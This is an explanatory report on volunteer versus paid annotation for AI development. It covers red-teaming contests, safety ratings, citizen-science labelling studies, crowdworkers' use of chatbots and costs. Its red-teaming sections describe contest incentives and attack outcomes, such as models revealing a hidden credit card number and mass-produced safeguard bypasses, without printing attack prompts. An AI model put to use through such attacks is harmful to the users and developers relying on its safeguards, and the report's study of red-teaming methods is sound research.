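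Whether an image is counted as harmful can depend on how many raters must object. If 40% of people would find an image harmful, a panel of five randomly chosen people has a 92% chance of including at least one who objects, but only a 32% chance of having a majority who do. A developer looking for possible problems should flag an image after one objection and then examine it more closely, but should require a majority when publishing a count of clear violations.

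Collecting more ratings measures the split more precisely but doesn't explain it. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains over 2.5 million safety ratings that large and diverse groups of raters gave to 1,340 conversations, yet it says more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating, badly designed tasks and low-quality items. The distinction matters because removing highly inconsistent raters can change many verdicts about harm, as Ghafouri and colleagues found.

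Judges also need the right background. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser of the 2023 DEF CON exercise says he couldn't grade several submissions in a trial run because he didn't know the relevant culture. He concluded that one person could sort submissions, but final grades needed more than one person. The 2024 judges faced similar problems with things that are illegal or taboo in one culture but accepted or even celebrated in another. Whether an answer was harmful also sometimes depended on why the user wanted it.

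### What prizes encourage people to look for

Contestants have good reason to look for failures that are quick to produce and easy to prove. At DEF CON in 2023, the two most popular tasks were getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number and getting it to make a mathematical error. Together they accounted for 23% of all conversations, while getting a model to give false information about citizens' rights accounted for under 2%. The popular tasks may have been more fun, but either way, a developer would have learned much less about the unpopular ones.

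The 2024 exercise gives clearer evidence that prizes affect what people submit. On the first day, the judges introduced $50 bounties for interesting single failures, alongside $500 for systematic ones. People then mass-produced attacks that got past the model's safeguards, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. If a single failure takes ten minutes to find and a systematic one takes five hours to demonstrate, the small bounty pays $300 an hour and the large one $100.

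But the small bounties also encouraged people to continue. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who started by reporting single failures, then learned to demonstrate systematic ones and won $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid out. They doubt that he would have persisted without the early $50 prizes. They recommend keeping small rewards but limiting them.

Adversarial Nibbler's scoring had a different problem, which was that it favoured obvious failures. Entrants got 0.2 points for each of the five raters who called the request safe and the image unsafe. An explicit image could earn a full point because everyone recognises it, while a stereotype that only one rater recognised would earn 0.2. The contest multiplied scores by a measure of creativity to encourage variety, but over half of the submissions still contained sexual images. The scoring may not be the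 reason, since the contest had no version with different scoring to compare against.

Organisers have tried several other ways to encourage variety. The 2026 Singapore challenge set points according to how often people solved each task, which can make rare successes worth more. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* rules for the spring 2025 contest offered $100 each to the first 50 newcomers who succeeded, which could bring in people with new ideas. The rules also banned contestants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the contest. This reduces copying but also stops people from building on each other's discoveries.

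### Why counts aren't failure rates

Volunteers who choose their own targets can make two equally safe models look very different. Suppose both models fail on 20% of attempts at an easy target and 2% of attempts at a hard one. If volunteers make 900 attempts at the easy target and 100 at the hard one on model A, and the reverse on model B, model A will fail about 182 times and model B about 38 times. Model A looks almost five times worse only because volunteers tried the easy target on it more often.

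The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt, session or submission. In the spring 2025 contest, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions but only about 3.4% of attempts, because people could try repeatedly within a session. In the later contest, about 13% of submissions succeeded but only 3% of all attempts did, because people mostly submitted attacks that already seemed to have worked.

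Dziemian and colleagues reduced some of these problems. They hid the models' names and gave each person a random default model, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest. Comparisons between models are therefore more believable than the rates. Attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their instructions, which real attackers rarely can, and the organisers asked some companies to switch off their extra filters. The researchers warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

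To estimate how often ordinary users encounter a failure, a developer could have people check a random sample of real conversations. The sample has to be large when failures are rare. If a sample of 30,000 conversations contains no failures, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. Random sampling is also a poor way to discover rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it.

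Measuring how well a model resists attack needs a different sample. Organisers could assign people to models and tasks at random, give everyone the same number of attempts, count the unsuccessful ones and repeat each attack several times. The result would apply only to attackers with similar skills, and volunteers might enjoy assigned tasks less than choosing their own targets. They would also have less freedom to go straight to a weakness nobody else has thought of, as a Khmer speaker might. A developer may therefore need one exercise to find flaws and another to measure them. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) lists "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among the lessons from Microsoft's work.

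### Protecting volunteers from harm

Red teamers can see a lot of disturbing material, and unlike content moderators, they help to create it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that helping to create it brings its own risks to mental health. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, found that the better someone was at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. One participant found a prepared list of prompts reassuring because they hadn't come up with the requests themselves.

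The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON exercise had a therapist on call, but none of the roughly 2,200 participants asked for help. The organisers had already dropped image generators because they thought pictures would have a bigger psychological impact. AI Village concludes that distress isn't a concern with commercial text models. That seems too confident, since people spent less than an hour on the tasks and some effects may appear later.

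Longer contests allow much more exposure. One Adversarial Nibbler participant tried about 7,161 prompts in just over three months. Each prompt could produce 12 images, so they may have seen as many as 86,000. The organisers advised people to work in short sessions and take breaks, and gave them a direct way to contact the team, according to *DataPerf* (2022). They also thought it would be unethical to make participants check each other's images, so they hired professional raters who had access to support.

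*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that Anthropic warned its paid red teamers about what they might see, encouraged breaks, and let them preview a conversation and skip it. The company also paid for time instead of setting quotas, because quotas can add to the stress. A leaderboard that counts successes could put much the same pressure on volunteers, even though they don't have to take part.

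Volunteers also usually have no employer to offer counselling or notice that they are struggling, so the organisers and the companies that benefit should take on that responsibility. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests monitoring volunteers' mood and letting them choose topics they can tolerate. A contest could also limit how many entries count towards the leaderboard each day. This would protect the most active volunteers, and few new discoveries would be lost if the extra entries were mostly variations on earlier ones.

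## When can volunteers replace paid annotators?

Volunteers can replace paid annotators when enough suitable people find the task interesting, and when the developer can check their work and wait for it. When a few researchers gave similar tasks to both groups, volunteers usually did about as well as paid workers, and in one project they did much better. But payment was never the only difference between the groups. These comparisons also date from before ChatGPT, which some annotators now use to do their work.

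### Spotting planets

When a planet passes in front of its star, the star looks slightly dimmer for a few hours. Volunteers on Planet Hunters, a Zooniverse project, look for these dips in graphs of stars' brightness. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues gave some of the same graphs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Some graphs contained simulated dips, so the researchers knew the right answers.

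Researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to three pay schemes and set the rates so that everyone would earn about $5 an hour. In the table, precision is the share of people's marks that were on a dip, recall is the share of dips that they marked, and F1 combines the two.

| Group | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | 0.58 | 50 | 1.25 |
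| Paid by time | 0.713 | 0.497 | 0.59 | 35 | 1.35 |
| Paid by graph | 0.660 | 0.454 | 0.54 | 21 | 1.38 |
| Paid by mark | 0.635 | 0.485 | 0.55 | 28 | 1.90 |

The pay scheme affected workers' speed and the kind of mistakes they made. Workers paid by graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid by mark made about 40% more marks than those paid by time, and more of their marks were wrong. Workers paid by time were slower but had the best precision.

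Workers paid by time took more care, but each graph cost about 4.6 cents, compared with 3.3 cents when workers were paid by graph. At those rates, five careful opinions cost about as much as seven quick ones. Mao and colleagues scored individual marks, not combined ones, so their results don't show which is better value.

None of the schemes rewarded accuracy, but few workers seem to have exploited this. The researchers had set some limits, such as at least five seconds per graph and at most eight marks. Many workers also said they stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work. Some feared that the researchers would reject it, which would have hurt their chances of getting other jobs, a risk that volunteers don't face.

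Overall, volunteers were about as accurate as workers paid by time. The volunteers had lower precision on the most obvious dips but handled fainter ones better, perhaps because some were keen amateur astronomers. The two groups also used different interfaces. Planet Hunters asked registered volunteers extra questions, which may partly explain why they took 50 seconds per graph. Paid workers had a different tutorial and could take part only once, for up to an hour.

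### Labelling wetlands

In the Louisiana wetlands project, volunteers did much better than paid workers. Gandhi and colleagues compared each group's majority answers with those of experts. The volunteers' answers matched the experts' 89.6% of the time, compared with 70.4% for Mechanical Turk workers. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 67.1%, so the paid labels were of little use.

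Volunteers had the advantage of numbers, with about 48 votes per image against five from paid workers. But when the researchers randomly sampled five volunteer votes per image, accuracy fell only to 86.5%. Adding votes helped less after five per image, and less still after ten. Extra votes mainly helped on images of medium difficulty, where going from three votes to ten raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

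The payment scheme may have contributed to the gap. Each worker got a flat $1.30 and could label as many images as they liked. Gandhi and colleagues hoped this would discourage rushing, but someone who clicked at random earned as much as someone who looked carefully. Applying Dawid–Skene, which gives unreliable people less influence, raised the workers' accuracy by 12.5 points to about 83%. That closed most of the gap with the matched volunteer sample, so some of the workers were probably reliable. However, the same method lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 6.7 points, and researchers without expert labels wouldn't have known when to use it.

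A second set of images provides weaker evidence for the result. Experts reviewed only the images on which the two groups disagreed, and sided with the volunteers 74.6% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right on 75.9% of those images, so the volunteers may have done better only because they said "no" more often.

The analysis was also retrospective, and the two groups worked at different times. For the main set of images, most volunteers took part in the first half of 2021 and the paid workers in February 2022.

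### Medical text and attractive photographs

Tsueng, Nanis and colleagues (2016), in *Citizen Science for Mining the Biomedical Literature*, asked 212 volunteers to highlight disease names in 588 summaries of medical papers. The team had previously paid Mechanical Turk workers to do the same task. Both groups did best when the team accepted highlights made by at least 40% of readers. At that threshold, the volunteers' F1 score was 0.836, slightly below the paid workers' 0.875.

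One possible reason is that the paid project could block people who did badly, while the volunteer project let everyone continue. The two projects also explained the rules differently. Some of the readers' apparent errors came from the gold labels, which were inconsistent about whether to include words like "early-onset" in "early-onset breast cancer".

There is much less evidence about matters of taste. Redi and Povoa (2014), in *Crowdsourcing for rating image aesthetic appeal*, compared how well paid and volunteer crowds rate the attractiveness of photographs. The volunteers came from Facebook and the paid workers from Microworkers, where they earned $0.30 per 20 images. Only 32% of the 414 volunteers who opened the app finished a set of 20, compared with 67% of the 258 paid workers. Many volunteers left straight away because the app asked for access to their Facebook profiles.

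Among people who finished a set, 28% of volunteers and 34% of paid workers failed checks for careless rating. The difference came from one check, which removed anyone who gave more than one wrong answer about what a photograph showed. Each set had one such question, and paid workers rated about twice as many images each, so they had more chances to get two wrong. The other checks removed 20% of volunteers and 18% of paid workers, so the overall difference is not good evidence that volunteers were more careful. All of the checks measured attention or understanding, since nobody could mark the ratings themselves as right or wrong.

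### Why the results don't show the effect of pay

| Task and measure | Volunteers | Paid workers | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planets (F1) | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.59 | Interface, tutorial, experience |
| Labelling wetlands (accuracy with equal votes) | 86.5% | 70.4% | Recruitment, dates, progress counter |
| Highlighting diseases (F1) | 0.836 | 0.875 | Instructions, blocking of bad workers |
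| Rating photographs (passed the checks) | 72% | 66% | Recruitment, images per person |

Volunteers chose a project because they cared about it or were curious, while most paid workers were looking for a job. Any of the differences in the last column could also have affected the results. A comparison by Krause and Kizilcec, which Gandhi and colleagues cite, has the same problem. Its volunteers did about as well as paid workers on simple images and better on a complex task about websites. But on the images, the volunteers played a game while the paid workers did an ordinary labelling task.

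Researchers could isolate the effect of pay by recruiting everyone through the same appeal for volunteers and then paying a random half. This would show how pay changes the work of people willing to do it for free, but not how it changes who signs up, which may be the larger effect.

A developer choosing between two existing pools may not need to know why one is better. But the cause matters if the developer wants to improve the worse pool, because higher pay won't fix confusing instructions.

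### When annotators ask a chatbot

How often paid workers use AI seems to depend heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in summer 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as copying the questions and pasting in long answers. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small and nobody could confirm which answers came from AI, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

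Mao, Gandhi and Tsueng all compared volunteers with paid workers on Mechanical Turk. If a developer repeated their work there today, most of the paid workers' answers might come from a chatbot.

The best evidence on AI use by Prolific workers is more reassuring. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with records of their 712,930 submissions. The workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, but it had helped with only 1% of their submissions. The researchers couldn't see whether the workers had used other chatbots.

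About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so AI use can affect preference labels too. The people who ran the studies rarely noticed or objected. They paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI. But 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, so a project could prevent most of them if it could identify those workers.

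In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written ones. The overall rate of such answers could still be low, since one suspicious answer is enough for a researcher to say yes.

Much less is known about volunteers. The closest evidence comes from academic peer review, which is usually unpaid. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reviewers for ICML, a large machine learning conference. Of those told not to use AI at all, 22.5% said they had used it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its AI rules.

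Those reviewers had to serve because they had submitted papers, and writing a review takes much longer than casting a vote. Someone who visits Arena out of curiosity has little reason to ask another chatbot which answer to prefer, though points or an obligation to take part could give them one.

AI use can also make bad data look reliable. Suppose two people normally agree on 65% of pairs, but 80% of all labels come from one chatbot that always gives the same answer to the same pair. Both labels on a pair will come from the chatbot 64% of the time. If the chatbot agrees with people 65% of the time, overall agreement will rise to 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.65, or 87%, even though the developer is mostly paying for one chatbot's opinion.

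### What a volunteer project needs

Interest in the task is the most important condition, because volunteers have little other reason to stay. In the project by Tsueng and colleagues, people affected by a rare disease recruited others because they hoped the work would speed up research on the disease. One of them persuaded a military academy to take part, and its students and staff completed about 10% of the work. A company that needs people to check the formatting of 50,000 answers can't expect volunteers to be that enthusiastic, so it should pay annotators.

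Volunteers are better suited to short tasks that need little training. The disease project's training took under 20 minutes, but only 234 of the 331 people who finished its first proper lesson completed the rest. A task that needs a day of training would probably lose many more people. Paying volunteers for that day is a simple solution, although the project would then no longer be purely voluntary.

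Some items must also be checkable, such as pairs where one answer contains a definite error. Checks are just as necessary with paid workers, because payment doesn't guarantee that they do the work themselves.

Volunteer projects also need time, and recruitment can depend on publicity that a developer with a model to release next month can't plan around. Tsueng and colleagues started promoting their project five months before launch, but only about 40 people had signed up after the first ten days. A newspaper article then brought in many more, and volunteers submitted over half the work in the last of the four weeks.

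Finally, the volunteers must suit the task. Among people who answered the disease project's survey, 69% were women and 72% were 46 or older. OpenAssistant's respondents were mostly young men. Either group might be fine for highlighting disease names, but they could have very different ideas of a good chatbot, so a developer needs to know where the volunteers come from.

### Four annotation jobs

The strongest case for using volunteers is in collecting general chatbot preferences. People who bring their own questions are interested in the answers, voting takes one click, and sites like Arena have collected millions of votes. The main weakness is that volunteers tend to be people who enjoy testing chatbots, so a chatbot trained on their votes may suit them better than the people it is meant to serve. A developer can use volunteer votes for most of the data, but should also pay a smaller sample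 of the intended users and check whether their preferences differ.

Volunteers who judge specialist answers need to be specialists themselves. SciArena attracted researchers by offering them a tool they could use in their own work. Ordinary Arena votes are a poor substitute unless the developer also has specialist labels to weight them by. Volunteers without specialist knowledge can still help with narrow parts of the job, as they did with disease names, but they shouldn't decide which of two treatment plans is safer. If too few specialists volunteer, the developer will have to pay specialists.

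Developers may have little choice but to use volunteers for a minority language, because paid marketplaces may have few speakers of it. Speakers often have a strong reason to help, since better AI in their language benefits them directly. But the project may depend on one or two people, as Aya did in some languages. One sensible approach is to recruit volunteers through schools, broadcasters or community groups and pay at least three speakers to review every item. Paying reviewers makes the work more dependable, but three people still aren't a representative sample of the language's speakers.

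The case for replacing paid annotators with volunteers is weakest for safety ratings. Training on Arena votes made models less safe, and rating safety can be distressing. Volunteers also choose what to look at, so they may skip the dull or unpleasant items that most need a rating. Paid raters from varied backgrounds, with clear rules and access to support, are a better default. Volunteers are still useful for finding new failures, which paid raters can assess.

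### What unpaid work costs

Volunteers label for free, but recruiting and supporting them takes staff time. Tsueng and colleagues estimated that using volunteers saved $573.60, based on what paid workers had cost. In 28 days, the team posted 204 tweets, wrote nine blog posts and eight newsletters, and had about 466 email interactions with volunteers. If each email interaction took five minutes, email alone took 39 hours, and the project saved less than $15 per hour of that work.

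Larger projects can spread these costs over more labels. Suppose a volunteer site costs $20,000 to build and promote and 2 cents per vote to run, while a paid project costs $2,000 to set up and 50 cents per vote. The volunteer site is cheaper only if the developer needs more than 37,500 votes. If it takes two volunteer votes to match one paid vote, the threshold rises to the equivalent of about 39,000 paid votes. Lower quality therefore adds little to the total cost, but the site has to attract twice as many votes, which could take twice as long.

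Recruiting volunteers can also take longer. Gandhi and colleagues needed several months to gather most of their 835 volunteers for the main set of images, while they recruited 156 paid workers within one month for about $200, before any platform fees. The paid workers' labels turned out to be poor, but a developer may still be willing to spend $200 to find obvious problems in new instructions before giving them to volunteers.

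### Is it fair not to pay?

Unpaid labour is easier to justify when the public gets the result, as with OpenAssistant's free dataset. Arena's visitors help a company make money, but they get free access to expensive models, and many would probably visit even if nobody counted their votes. The case for payment is stronger when a company asks people to follow instructions, meet targets or do work it would otherwise have paid for.

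Lyons and Zhang's volunteers were no less willing to take part when told that they would replace paid assistants. That may be a reasonable choice for each volunteer, but their consent alone doesn't justify the replacement, because the assistants still lose the work.

Paid projects can be unfair too. Workers in the planet experiment earned about $5 an hour, less than the $6 that many experienced workers aimed for. The wetlands project paid a flat fee that came to about 1.2 cents per image. A worker who labelled 106 images, the average, and spent ten seconds on each would have earned about $4.40 an hour.

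Unequal access to volunteering is unfair, and it also affects the data. Gandhi and colleagues note that citizen science volunteers are overwhelmingly white and educated. If only people with spare time and money can contribute, a chatbot trained on their votes will reflect their preferences. Payment can bring in people who couldn't otherwise take part.

A company should at least tell volunteers who will use their labels and whether it will profit from them. It could also publish the data where privacy allows, and offer to pay people whose contributions have become a part-time job.

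### Using both groups

A developer can use volunteers for most of the labels and pay annotators to fill the gaps, such as under-represented age groups or subjects that nobody volunteers for. It should record which group each label came from. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a change in the data comes from a change in people's tastes or in the mix of annotators.

Experts can also check only the items on which volunteers and paid workers disagree, as they did for the wetlands project's second set of images. This saves time but misses items on which both groups make the same mistake. Suppose the two groups disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions that have right answers. If both are wrong on 10% of the other 800, experts who check only the disagreements will miss 80 errors. Also checking a random 100 of those 800 would be enough to reveal the problem, since the experts should find about ten errors.

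Before relying on volunteers, a developer should run a pilot in which both groups judge the same items. For a general chatbot, it could work like this:

1. Choose 400 pairs in which one answer contains a definite error, and 400 ordinary pairs based on real users' questions.
2. Give both groups the same instructions and web page, and show the pairs in random order.
3. Collect five votes per pair from each group, with a limit of 20 votes per person, so that each group includes at least 200 people.
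4. Ask some people to repeat a few comparisons a week later.
5. Record how long recruitment takes, how many people leave, and the full cost, including staff time.

The pairs with definite errors test accuracy. The developer might decide in advance to accept volunteers if their majority labels are at most 5 percentage points less accurate than the paid group's. If both groups are actually right on 90% of these pairs, 400 pairs should usually be enough to rule out a larger gap. With only 100 pairs, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

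The ordinary pairs show whether the groups have different tastes, for example in how often they choose the longer answer. If individuals' rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference of less than about 4 points between the groups could be due to chance. A larger difference doesn't show which group is right. For that, the developer needs a third group drawn from the people who will use the chatbot. A company building a chatbot for pensioners should ask 200 pensioners, even if the other two groups agree.

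The pilot can also test the effect of pay. After people sign up as volunteers, the developer could offer a random half of them the same rate as the paid group. If payment doesn't change their work but the paid workers still do worse, the gap is more likely to come from recruitment or screening than from the volunteers being unpaid.

A pilot will attract the keenest volunteers first, so the developer should repeat part of it a few months later with the current volunteers, including any who have joined since. If accuracy has fallen or preferences have shifted, the developer can start paying for some of the labels before the volunteer data becomes a problem.
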